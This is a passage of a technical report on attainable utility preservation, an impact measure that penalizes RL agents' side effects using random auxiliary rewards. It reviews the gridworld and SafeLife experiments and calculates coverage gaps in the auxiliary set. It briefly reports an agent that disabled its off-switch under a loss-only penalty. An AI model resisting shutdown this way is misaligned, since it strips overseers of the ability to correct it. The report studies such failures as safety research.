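# Coverage gaps of randomly sampled auxiliary reward functions in impact measures

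## How random auxiliary goals are used to penalize side effects

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for training an artificial agent to do its task without needlessly damaging its surroundings. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. AUP is an *impact measure*, a formula that measures how much an action changes the world so that training can penalize the change. It does this using a small set of other goals, often random, that are outside the agent's task. AUP penalizes an action if it changes how well the agent could pursue those goals, so the choice of goals determines which kinds of damage are penalized.

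A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its designers would not want. In an example from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), an agent rewarded for crossing a room may break the furniture to get across sooner. Similarly, a factory robot whose only reward is one point per widget loses nothing by spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers if that lets it make widgets faster. The designers could add a penalty for each of these, but Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that nobody can list every bad effect, because each action can have many effects.

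AUP works without a list of side effects to avoid. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reasoned in *Conservative Agency* that serious damage tends to hurt many objectives at once, including the correct one that the designers failed to write down. For example, spilled paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every objective that needs something the machine could have made. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary objectives will then often stay able to pursue the correct one. The paper describes reward design as a game with many rounds, in which designers supply a reward, watch what goes wrong and correct it. Mistakes are tolerable as long as none of them makes the correction useless.

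Alexander Turner, the first author, later described two uses for this kind of research on the podcast AXRP (2021). The practical use was to keep a robot from breaking things. The other was to let a very capable system pursue an imperfect objective without changing the world much. He had by then lost much of his enthusiasm for the second use, partly because competing developers would each feel pressure to allow a little more impact.

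### Terms

At each time step the agent is in some *state* $s$, a full description of the situation, and takes an *action* $a$. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each state-action pair. A *policy* is a rule that picks the agent's action in every state. Training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Reward received $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so later reward counts for less. A reward of 1 received ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.96 at $\gamma = 0.996$.

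The *attainable utility* of a reward function at a state is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from there under that function. The *Q-function* $Q_R(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent takes action $a$ first. In practice, a program learns an estimate of it from experience. The *no-op*, written $\varnothing$, is the action of doing nothing.

The agent receives the *primary reward* for doing the assigned task. The *auxiliary rewards* $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which together make up the *auxiliary set*, are used only for measurement, and the agent never receives them. "Auxiliary goals" is the common and convenient name, but *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* warns in a footnote that treating reward functions as goals can mislead, since reward in training mostly reinforces whatever computation led to it. This matters little for the penalty, which depends on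 the auxiliary rewards only through their Q-values.

### The penalty

With those terms, the reward that an AUP agent trains on is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|.$$

For each auxiliary reward, the method computes the absolute difference between the Q-value of the action under consideration and the Q-value of doing nothing. It averages these differences, multiplies the average by the *penalty weight* $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from the primary reward. At each step, the comparison starts from the agent's current state, so doing nothing is never penalized.

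An invented example, with no published experiment behind it, shows the arithmetic. A robot stands on a square grid. Directly north of it sits a jig (a fragile guide that holds parts in place), and beyond the jig is the spot where the robot makes widgets. The robot can step east, to go around, or push north and crush the jig. There are three auxiliary rewards, and each pays 1 for every time step on which its condition holds:

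- the robot is at the charger, three squares east of where it started;
- the robot is at the window, three squares west;
- the robot is at the workbench, one square east and one south, and the jig is intact.

Let $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that reaches a square with reward 1 after $k$ steps and stays there collects a discounted total of $0.9^k + 0.9^{k+1} + \dots = 10 \times 0.9^k$. If the robot first does nothing, it reaches the charger after four steps, because it waits for one and walks for three, so the Q-value is $10 \times 0.9^4 = 6.56$. If it first steps east, it reaches the charger after three steps, and the Q-value is 7.29. The other Q-values are calculated in the same way.

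| Auxiliary reward | Q, no-op | Q, step east | Change | Q, crush jig | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 6.56 | 7.29 | 0.73 | 5.90 | 0.66 |
| Window | 6.56 | 5.90 | 0.66 | 5.90 | 0.66 |
| Workbench, jig intact | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Sum | 20.41 | | 2.20 | | 8.60 |
| Average | | | 0.73 | | 2.87 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.37 for stepping east and 1.43 for crushing the jig. Nearly all of the difference comes from the workbench, which becomes permanently worthless once the jig is gone.

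Walking is also penalized, and the size of the penalty depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. At 0.9, the penalty for the destructive move is about four times the penalty for the harmless one. At 0.996, the penalties are 249 for the destructive move and 2.96 for the harmless one, a ratio of 84, because a one-step delay hardly matters when future rewards are barely discounted, while a permanent loss matters far more. Turner and colleagues saw this in their gridworld experiments, where low values of $\gamma$ put a substantial penalty on mere movement.

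*Conservative Agency* uses a slightly different formula. It adds up the changes where the later work averages them, and then divides by a scaling term, the sum of the no-op Q-values:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

In the example, the robot could have attained a total of 20.41 across the three auxiliary rewards by waiting a step. Dividing by this total gives penalties of 0.11 and 0.42 before multiplication by $\lambda$. The division corrects for the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying all three rewards by ten would make every change ten times larger without altering the best way to pursue each of them.

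Dividing by SCALE only partly solves this problem. Adding a constant 1 to each auxiliary reward raises every Q-value in the table by 10. The changes in Q-value stay the same, but SCALE rises to 50.41, so the scaled penalty for crushing the jig drops from 0.42 to 0.17. Turner and colleagues show that the constant also cancels if the divisor is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that introduced AUP, had proposed a divisor of this kind, the impact of spending a tiny amount of energy on making one paperclip. The 2020 version does no scaling, so its users have to choose $\lambda$ with the size of the auxiliary rewards in mind.

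### Why gains count

In the table, the step east brings the robot closer to the charger, and the penalty counts that gain the same as a loss of equal size. This seems wrong at first, because people don't object to a robot becoming better able to do the right thing.

A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from becoming better able to resist correction. Suppose the robot predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can attain nothing under any auxiliary reward. Hiding in a corner of the factory keeps it running, which raises every auxiliary Q-value relative to the no-op, so the penalty for hiding would be zero. Turner and colleagues tested a variant of that kind, and the agent disabled its off-switch.

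More generally, *Towards a New Impact Measure* counts an action as having impact if, compared with doing nothing, it uses up resources that other goals would have needed or gathers the sort of power that helps with nearly any goal. But the absolute value does not distinguish between power and a harmless convenience, so the penalty also applies to a robot that tidies a cluttered corridor and can now get everywhere faster.

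### The gridworld study

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* used five gridworlds, tiny levels in which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put for at most 20 steps. Each level held one temptation:

- In *Options*, the shortest path to the goal shoves a crate into a corner, and the agent cannot get it out again.
- In *Damage*, a human paces across the route.
- In *Correction*, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch.
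- In *Offset*, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the question is whether it then puts the vase back to cancel its own impact.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is on its way to a human, and the agent should let it arrive.

For each trial, the program made thirty auxiliary rewards, each by assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the level, without regard to crates, humans or vases. The agent learned all the Q-values by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate for each pair of state and action. It explored randomly for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its current best guess for 2,000 more. The discount factor was 0.996 and the penalty weight 0.67. Turner and colleagues gave each result 1 point for completing the task and deducted 2 for the side effect, then averaged the scores over 50 trials. The agent never observed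 the deduction.

Turner and colleagues compared the AUP agent with an ordinary Q-learner, which took the shortest route and so wedged the crate in Options and hit the human in Damage. The AUP agent avoided both side effects and still finished. It got the best possible outcome on four of the five levels. It failed Correction because it compares only one step ahead, and a shutdown two steps away barely affects that comparison. A second version, with a perfect model of the level and nine-step planning, passed all five.

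The penalty weight $\lambda$ worked only within a certain range. In Options, the agent caused the side effect again when $\lambda$ was small, and it never finished the task when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every auxiliary Q-value is zero. The summed change then equals SCALE, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the agent's net reward for reaching the goal is $1 - \lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

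Turner and colleagues used thirty auxiliary rewards by default, but when they varied the number, they reported that "merely *five* sufficed" in levels with a few dozen states. A small sample hurt performance most in Options, which had significantly more states than the other levels. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli wrote that the gridworlds had required many auxiliary rewards.

### The correlation hypothesis

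Because a handful of random reward functions was enough to penalize side effects, Turner and colleagues inferred that attainable utilities are correlated, meaning that an action that hurts the agent's prospects under one reward function usually hurts them under many others. If attainable utilities were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

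Everyday examples also suggest that a person's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Someone who goes hiking can no longer reach the airport quickly, whatever their reason for wanting to get there. In the AXRP interview, Turner added that death ends one's ability to do anything, while a speed boost helps with almost everything. He also said that in 2019 he had no formal account of why the correlation should hold, and that he wrote a second paper to look for one. When a single random reward later reduced damage in SafeLife, a test game with billions of states, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli again suspected that correlation was the reason.

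The gridworld results are decent evidence of correlation within those five levels, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Each of the thirty auxiliary rewards assigned every state its own value, so each distinguished a crate in the corner from a crate in the open. Rewards computed from a few features of an image may not distinguish the two at all. Each level also had only one side effect, which happened immediately. And because a correlation is a tendency across many reward functions and actions, a particular kind of damage could still lower the designers' true objective while barely affecting the few rewards in the sample.

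### Coverage gaps

In theory, the 2018 proposal avoided this problem because its auxiliary set contained every computable utility function. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that, with a set that large, an agent cannot change its ability to pursue its own objective without also changing its ability to pursue some other one. This guarantee does not extend to a finite sample.

If we remove the workbench from the table and keep the charger and the window, stepping east changes the Q-values by 1.39 in total and crushing the jig changes them by 1.31, so the destructive move now gets a slightly smaller penalty than the careful one. The entire 1.31 comes from walking, and breaking the jig adds nothing because the robot can get to the charger and the window just as well without it.

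An effect *registers* when it changes the Q-value of at least one auxiliary reward. A *coverage gap* is a kind of real impact that does not register with an auxiliary set, or registers too weakly to change what the agent does. Raising $\lambda$ can help when an effect registers weakly, but not when it doesn't register at all. With the workbench gone, the loss of the jig adds zero to the penalty for any $\lambda$, so only a different auxiliary set can help.

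If the workbench reward is restored and 27 rewards unrelated to the jig are added, the set has thirty rewards. The penalty then registers the loss of the jig again, but averaging dilutes it: a change of 7.29 in one Q-value adds 2.43 to an average over three rewards and only 0.24 to an average over thirty. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that adds 0.024 to the penalty. If crushing the jig gains more primary reward than that, other penalties being equal, the agent crushes it. Dividing by SCALE dilutes the loss in much the same way, because the divisor grows with the set. A larger $\lambda$ can close this kind of gap, but it also increases the penalty on every ordinary step, and in the gridworlds a $\lambda$ above 1 kept the agent from ever finishing its task.

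## What one random reward caught and missed in SafeLife

The gridworld study gave every state of a level its own random number, which works only when there are few states. A SafeLife level has billions of states, and an agent would need an impractical amount of experience to learn Q-values for a reward with no pattern. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues therefore used just one auxiliary reward, computed by a neural network that turns the game screen into a single number. Side effects fell by almost three quarters on one task but by only one quarter on another.

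### The game and its four tasks

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is either alive or dead. At each time step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies, and all other cells stay the same. Some patterns are stable under these rules, such as a 2×2 block, in which every cell has three living neighbors. But one extra living cell in the wrong place can set off changes that destroy the whole pattern.

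SafeLife adds an agent to the grid. It can move in four directions, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. It can push crates but not walls. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The agent earns three points for every living cell it adds to a blue target area, one for every red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. It loses points if its work comes undone. Green cells don't affect the score. They are often among the targets or in the agent's path, and an agent that only maximizes points will go straight through them.

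Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent fills target areas in a level where nothing moves by itself. Append-still is the same task with more green cells, and append-spawn adds spawners. In prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells from a still level.

### What the score counts and leaves out

SafeLife's side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to turn one arrangement into another. In Wainwright and Eckersley's formula, moving a cell by $d$ squares adds $\tanh(d/5)$ to the score, and every missing or surplus cell adds 1. By this formula, moving a cell one square adds 0.20, and losing a 2×2 block adds 4. The second figure agrees with the rule of thumb in Turner and colleagues' paper that disturbing a green pattern adds about 4.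 An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores zero.

SafeLife's side effect score also counts surplus green cells as damage. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, point out that an agent that makes green cells multiply can therefore score worse than one that destroys them all. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the green cells represent.

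The larger problem is that the score counts only green cells. SafeLife can compute the same distance for any type of cell, and in Wainwright and Eckersley's own results, the choice of cell type changes which agent looks safer. They trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On a task with red cells to remove and spawners nearby, a penalty of 0.5 per cell lowered the damage to green cells from 0.28 to 0.23 of the maximum but raised the damage to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91. Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the unpenalized agent had left the yellow cells mostly alone. The penalized agent had a reason to destroy the new yellow patterns, since they were not there at the start.

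Turner and colleagues report side effects only for green cells, so we don't know what their agents did to spawners, yellow cells and crates. This omission matters most for append-spawn, which has the most other objects to disturb. Their paper also defines the true objective to encode preferences about the green patterns, so that a low side-effect score preserves it "by construction". The evidence that AUP preserves value for the true objective is therefore limited to green cells. An auxiliary set could have a serious coverage gap for everything else in the level without changing the score.

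### Three phases of training

The AUP agent's 5 million steps of training came in three phases:

1. **Encoder (100,000 steps).** An agent acts at random in the training levels and stores what it observes. A continuous Bernoulli variational autoencoder (CB-VAE) then learns from the stored frames. This is a pair of networks: the encoder compresses a frame into one number, and the decoder tries to redraw the frame from that number. The encoder's output becomes the auxiliary reward.
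2. **Q-function (1 million steps).** An agent trains to collect as much of the auxiliary reward as it can, while a network learns the Q-value of each action. This agent exists only to supply the measurement.
3. **Task (3.9 million steps).** A new agent trains on the primary reward minus the penalty. The Q-function from the second phase stays frozen, so any mistakes in it stay too.

With one auxiliary reward, the penalty shrinks to $\lambda\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)|$. No other rewards dilute it, and none back it up.

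Turner and colleagues call the reward "randomly generated", but it is random in a weaker sense than the gridworld rewards, whose values were drawn from a distribution. Here the randomness comes from the random exploration and the training of the networks. The encoder learns to output whichever single number best helps the decoder redraw the screen. The result is interesting because nobody chose that number for its connection to green cells.

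The penalty weight $\lambda$ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during the third phase, so that the agent could learn its task before being pushed to earn the same reward with less damage. If the penalty is too heavy too early, the agent avoids it by doing nothing. The discount factor was 0.97, which in the invented example of the robot and the jig would make the penalty for crushing the jig about twelve times the penalty for stepping aside.

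The extra phases cost some computing time. An AUP run took 8 GPU-hours, against 6 for the same algorithm without a penalty.

### Five agents on the same levels

Turner and colleagues compared five agents:

- **PPO** trained on the primary reward alone with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. It is the unpenalized agent against which the paper measures the others.
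- **DQN** also trained on the primary reward alone, with deep Q-networks, an older standard algorithm.
- **AUP** went through the three phases above, with PPO as the underlying algorithm.
- **The random-projection variant** skipped the encoder. Its auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the values in a shrunken image of the screen.
- **The state-change agent**, which the paper calls "Naive", paid a penalty for roughly every cell that differed from the level's starting state.

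For each task, the program generated four sets of eight levels. Turner and colleagues trained each method five times on three of the sets and three times on the fourth, for 18 runs in all, except that they did not run DQN on the fourth set. They tuned their settings on append-still-easy and did not change them afterward. Agents trained for an extra million steps on append-still, and agents for append-spawn spent their first 2 million steps on append-still-easy levels. AUP's two preparatory phases counted toward its total steps, so it trained on the actual task for fewer steps than PPO did.

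| Task | AUP's side effects (PPO = 100%) | AUP's reward | Random projection | State-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Above PPO | Side effects like DQN's; less reward than AUP | Few side effects; less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Level with PPO | Same as PPO on both | Far fewer side effects than AUP; less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Below PPO and DQN | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Fewer side effects than AUP; less reward |
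| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO | About 52% of PPO's side effects; reward like AUP's | Usually no reward at all |

The most striking result was on **append-still-easy**, where AUP had 27.8% of PPO's side effects. AUP started on the task 1.1 million steps late and still caught up with PPO's reward by step 2.5 million. But Turner and colleagues had tuned AUP on this task, and the 27.8% is not very stable. In a separate sweep over settings, the same default configuration had just over half of PPO's side effects on this task.

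On **prune-still-easy**, the single reward reduced the damage by only a quarter. Some of the remaining damage was avoidable, since the state-change agent avoided far more of it in the same levels, although it collected less reward. The paper doesn't explain why AUP reduced damage so much less here than on the append tasks.

**Append-still** is the only task on which AUP's caution clearly hurt its performance. AUP's episode length settled at about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO, and AUP earned less reward.

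**Append-spawn** looks like the hardest of the four tasks, yet AUP beat PPO on everything the paper measured. It collected more reward in two thirds of the time PPO took and disturbed fewer than half as many green cells. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the random-projection variant. One sentence groups it with DQN as doing extremely poorly. A few lines later, the paper reports that it matched AUP on reward and cut PPO's side effects by 48%, and repeats in the discussion section that it worked well. The favorable account is probably right, since it includes a figure and appears twice.

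The state-change agent did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three still tasks, but it had an advantage there because, when nothing moves by itself, a penalty on changed cells measures almost the same thing as the side-effect score. When spawners keep changing the cells, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, and on append-spawn it wandered and usually earned no reward.

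It earned less on the still tasks as well, and here the theory behind AUP helps. A penalty on changed cells costs the same whether the agent moves a crate aside or wedges it into a corner for good. Turner and colleagues prove that AUP has to be more lenient about the first. Suppose the agent can certainly get from one state to another in at most $k$ steps, and back again in at most $k$. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

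$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.97$, this bound is 1.97 for a change that takes two steps to undo, while the largest possible difference for any change is 33.3. An action that is easy to reverse can therefore receive only a small penalty. However, the proof applies to exact attainable utilities, whereas SafeLife used a network's estimates. The proof also gives no lower bound on the penalty for permanent changes, so it doesn't determine whether shattering a green pattern changes the encoder's Q-value by a lot or not at all.

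Turner and colleagues take the random-projection results as a sign that AUP works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative rewards. That seems generous, because the variant did well on append-spawn but achieved nothing on prune-still-easy, so the choice of random reward clearly matters in SafeLife. The comparison with the encoder version is also imperfect. The paper lists a penalty weight of 0.001 for the random projection, while the encoder version's weight rises to 0.1. The two rewards have different sizes, so the weights are not directly comparable, but some of the gap between the variants could come from a weaker penalty rather than a less informative reward.

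### How much the design can establish

The main difficulty in judging coverage is that the side-effect score counts broken patterns without recording why they broke. An AUP agent might destroy a green pattern because the loss doesn't change the auxiliary Q-value, because the primary reward outweighs the penalty, or by mistake. Wainwright and Eckersley's own agents were far from perfectly trained and often disrupted the board by mistake. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know how much the Q-value changed each time a pattern broke. Turner and colleagues did not publish this, though they do say that the learned Q-functions need to be better understood. The shares of damage avoided, 25% on prune-still-easy and 72% on append-still-easy, therefore don't measure how much of the damage affected the auxiliary Q-value.

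The reductions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. AUP learned faster than PPO on append-still-easy, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty may have worked partly as *reward shaping*, an extra signal that happens to make a task easier to learn. A more competent agent may do less damage without any sensitivity to green cells. Burden and colleagues studied PPO and DQN agents without an impact penalty, over 13,000 episodes per agent. Longer episodes tended to have more side effects, and the best-rewarded episodes had very few. Greater competence could therefore explain some of the improvement on append-spawn, where AUP finished sooner and earned more, but not the improvement on append-still, where AUP did less damage even though its episodes were much longer than PPO's.

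When Burden and colleagues doubled PPO's training from 5 to 10 million steps, its average side-effect score fell by about a quarter, from 0.324 to 0.241, with no penalty. Those were append tasks with a different mix of levels, so the numbers don't carry over to prune-still-easy. But they suggest that ordinary differences in training can produce a one-quarter reduction.

The main comparison scored all the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. It shows that AUP can find a careful way through familiar levels, but not that it would be careful in a new one. The sweep on append-still-easy is more encouraging. It included a setting in which every episode took place in a new level, and even AUP's worst configuration there had a lower side-effect score than PPO. However, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

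The eighteen runs per task share four sets of levels, so the experiment covers only a small sample of levels. Turner and colleagues plotted each set separately and concluded that AUP's performance is sensitive to which levels the generator produces. They ran the whole data collection only once. NeurIPS reviewers raised related concerns about the submitted version. One noted that several of the main learning curves overlapped heavily, and asked what having 46% of PPO's side effects would mean in a more realistic environment. Another was enthusiastic but thought the paper should count only as a proof of concept that AUP can scale, not as a thorough evaluation. That assessment is about right, because the experiment is good evidence that one unsupervised reward can make an agent noticeably more careful in a complicated world, but weak evidence about how much more careful it becomes, or what it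 becomes careful about.

SafeLife's navigation levels would have been a more revealing test. In them, the agent has to reach the exit through either fragile green patterns or chaotic yellow ones that grow back after a disturbance. The damage looks much the same at the moment of contact, but only the damage to the green patterns is permanent. An auxiliary reward that registers permanent losses should steer the agent toward the yellow side. Turner and colleagues mention the navigation tasks as future work.

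### What remained unexplained

Turner and colleagues said their results surprised them. It is unclear why one random reward did well in SafeLife's vastly larger levels when the small Options gridworld had needed about five, or why sets of more than two did worse. It is also unclear how much of the effect is reward shaping, and why compressing the screen into one number produces a reward that an agent can learn to pursue.

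Their tentative answer to the first question is the correlation hypothesis. It fits append-spawn well enough but fits prune-still-easy badly, because shattering a green pattern should be just as bad for most reward functions when the task is to remove red cells. It also doesn't explain the problems with larger sets. If the Q-values moved together, averaging over eight would give about the same penalty as using one. Poorly learned Q-functions might account for both failures, in which case the correlation could be real but the estimates too rough to show it.

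### Later work

Independent replications of AUP in SafeLife are hard to find, as are later studies that test a different auxiliary set there. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the 2020 experiments with the same figures and the same contradictory sentences about the random projection. The paper's percentages therefore still rest on the original runs.

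Other SafeLife research took different approaches. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a second agent only to keep side effects low, and pulled the working agent's choices toward that agent's. They tested on 100 levels not used in training, a stronger design than scoring on the training levels. But the second agent learned from SafeLife's own side-effect signal, so its designers had in effect specified what it should protect. They describe AUP as complementary but did not run it. In October 2020, *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (Wainwright, 2020) announced a public benchmark. An early report on it, Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, covers only PPO and DQN.

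In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, the programmer udeepam adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The project's page has code for learning the auxiliary Q-function and training against it, but no results.

Turner's next experiments with AUP used small gridworlds again. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, agents act for a while before they learn which reward to pursue. Across 1,000 random rewards, the AUP agent did better than an unpenalized one in 780 cases on the Options level and in 493 on Damage. The Damage result is no better than chance, although the AUP agent's wins there were larger on average than its losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and lists three limitations of the original method: it needs the optimal Q-function of every auxiliary reward, it has no principled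 way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target, and it provides no guarantee about how often an agent will cause harm. The first two limitations affected the SafeLife experiments, which replaced the optimal Q-functions with a network's estimate after a million steps and took $\lambda$ from tuning on the easiest append task.

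## Calculating which losses a random sample registers

The experiments show that a few random rewards can make an agent more careful, but not which losses those rewards register. This section answers part of that question by calculation, using small invented worlds in which every Q-value is exact, so learning errors don't affect the results. The calculations were done for this report unless the text names a source.

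### When the agent follows a fixed policy

The simplest case is an agent that keeps to one policy whatever the reward. For each state, add up the agent's expected future visits, counting a visit $t$ steps ahead as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Turner calls the resulting list of numbers, one per state, a *visit distribution*. If $f(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to state $s$, the value of the policy under a reward function $R$ is

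$$V_R = \sum_s f(s)\,R(s).$$

The visits always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$, so an action can only move visits from some states to others. Let $d(s)$ be the change in visits to state $s$ when the agent acts instead of doing nothing. Under the auxiliary reward $R_i$, the value changes by $\sum_s d(s)R_i(s)$. With $k$ rewards, the penalty depends on the action only through these $k$ sums.

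In a world with $N$ states, only $N-1$ of the numbers in $d$ can vary freely, because all $N$ must add up to zero. If $k$ is smaller than $N-1$, some changes in visits are *orthogonal* to all $k$ rewards, meaning that they come out as exactly zero under each one. These changes add nothing to the penalty, whatever its weight. Whether any of the agent's actions can cause such a change depends on the world.

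For example, suppose there are four states, A, B, C and D, and one auxiliary reward that assigns them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An action moves five discounted visits from B to A, which lowers the value by 1, and five from C to D, which raises it by 1, so the total doesn't change. A might be a factory with an injured worker and D a slightly tidier factory. The auxiliary value doesn't register the injury, even though the reward is different in every state.

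If the rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution after the change is chosen, the probability that its gains and losses cancel exactly is zero. The change will nearly always register, so it matters by how much. For independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the change in value averages zero, with a standard deviation equal to the length of $d$ (the square root of the sum of its squares) divided by $\sqrt{12}$. At $\gamma = 0.996$, moving all 250 visits from one state to another gives a standard deviation of 102. Moving them from a hundred states to a hundred others, in equal shares, gives 10. The second change affects far more states, but its many small gains and losses mostly cancel.

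The fixed-policy case is fairly close to practice. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues learned the auxiliary Q-function with a modified version of PPO, which estimates the value of the policy being trained rather than the optimal policy. They used one auxiliary reward in an environment with billions of states, so a single number had to represent the entire change in state visits.

The same argument applies to a more recent proposal, the agent described in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025). This agent has five ranked objectives, starting with deference to a human and ending with the task itself. The fourth is a version of AUP for an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. It takes $k$ auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1, computes the expected value of each under the agent's beliefs before and after an action, and averages the absolute changes.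 Nayebi proves that an optimal agent keeps this penalty at zero in a one-step setting.

A penalty of zero means only that $k$ expected values have stayed the same. In the four-state example, if the agent's belief moves from an even split between B and C to an even split between A and D, the expected utility is 0.5 before and after. Nayebi assumes no specific auxiliary utilities and relies on their diversity, but diversity can't remove the gap completely, because with more than $k+1$ states, some change of belief leaves all $k$ expected values unchanged. A separate, higher-ranked objective protects the off-switch, so the gap concerns other kinds of impact.

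### When the agent can choose the best policy

AUP's definition instead assumes the best policy for each reward. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of visit distributions that the agent can still bring about, then

$$V^*_R = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_s f(s)\,R(s).$$

Because attainable utility is a maximum over the agent's options, an action that only removes options lowers the attainable utility under $R$ only if it removes the best option for $R$ and leaves nothing equally good. Losing every other option makes no difference.

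Some options are not uniquely best under any reward function. Turner calls them *dominated* and gives the example of an agent that can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. If one state has a higher reward, staying there is better than alternating, and if the rewards are equal, alternating is no better than staying.

Suppose a ferry can moor at either bank of a river, and the auxiliary rewards depend only on where the ferry is. An action wastes fuel, leaving only enough for one crossing. The ferry can still go to whichever bank has the higher reward and stay there, so no attainable utility changes, although the passengers have lost their ferry service. Drawing more rewards of this type can't register this loss. The auxiliary set would need rewards that also depend on the fuel or the passengers.

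### The chance that a loss registers

For most losses, whether a random sample registers them depends on which auxiliary rewards are drawn. The chance that it does is easy to calculate in a toy world with $n$ possible outcomes, where the agent can reach any outcome in one step and then stay there forever. Each auxiliary reward assigns every outcome an independent random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose an action destroys a fraction $f$ of the outcomes. Under any one reward, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome is among the destroyed ones with probability $f$. The loss fails to register with all $k$ rewards with probability $(1-f)^k$. It therefore registers with probability

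$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

| Share of outcomes lost | 1 reward | 5 rewards | 30 rewards | Rewards needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 41% | 96% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% | 26% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 2,995 |

For small losses, a sample needs about $3/f$ rewards to have a 95% chance of registering the loss. The formula holds for any continuous reward distribution, not just the uniform one, as long as the draws are independent and identically distributed, because it depends only on which outcome has the highest reward.

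The number of outcomes doesn't appear in the formula either. One reward registers the loss of half the outcomes with probability 50%, whether there are ten outcomes or ten billion. This partly explains how a single reward could have any effect in SafeLife's enormous levels. The sample size needed depends on the share of outcomes that an action destroys, so a larger world doesn't by itself need a larger sample.

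### How far the value falls

A loss can register and still be too weak to affect the agent's choice. The best of $n$ independent uniform rewards is $n/(n+1)$ on average. Turner uses the two smallest cases, an average of 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 for a choice between two outcomes. If an action destroys $m$ of the $n$ outcomes, the average drop in the best available reward is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n-m}{n-m+1}=\frac{m}{(n+1)(n-m+1)}.$$

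With 30 outcomes, losing one lowers the average by 0.0011, and losing fifteen lowers it by only 0.030, from 0.968 to 0.938. The second drop is small because the best of the fifteen surviving outcomes is usually almost as good as the best of the original thirty.

These are rewards per time step. Multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns them into discounted totals, but the factor cancels when the method divides by SCALE, the sum of the no-op Q-values.

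### Choosing between a shortcut and a detour

Suppose the agent earns a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The short route destroys some of the 30 outcomes, and a safe route takes two steps longer. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the delay costs $1-0.996^2$, or about 0.008 of the reward. Let the penalty weight be 0.67, as in the gridworld study, and assume that the safe route has no penalty of its own. With a very large auxiliary set, the penalty is close to its average:

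| | Short route destroys 1 outcome | Short route destroys 15 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in value | 0.0011 | 0.030 |
| Drop divided by the no-op value | 0.0011 | 0.031 |
| Penalty at $\lambda = 0.67$ | 0.0007 | 0.021 |
| Cost of the detour | 0.008 | 0.008 |
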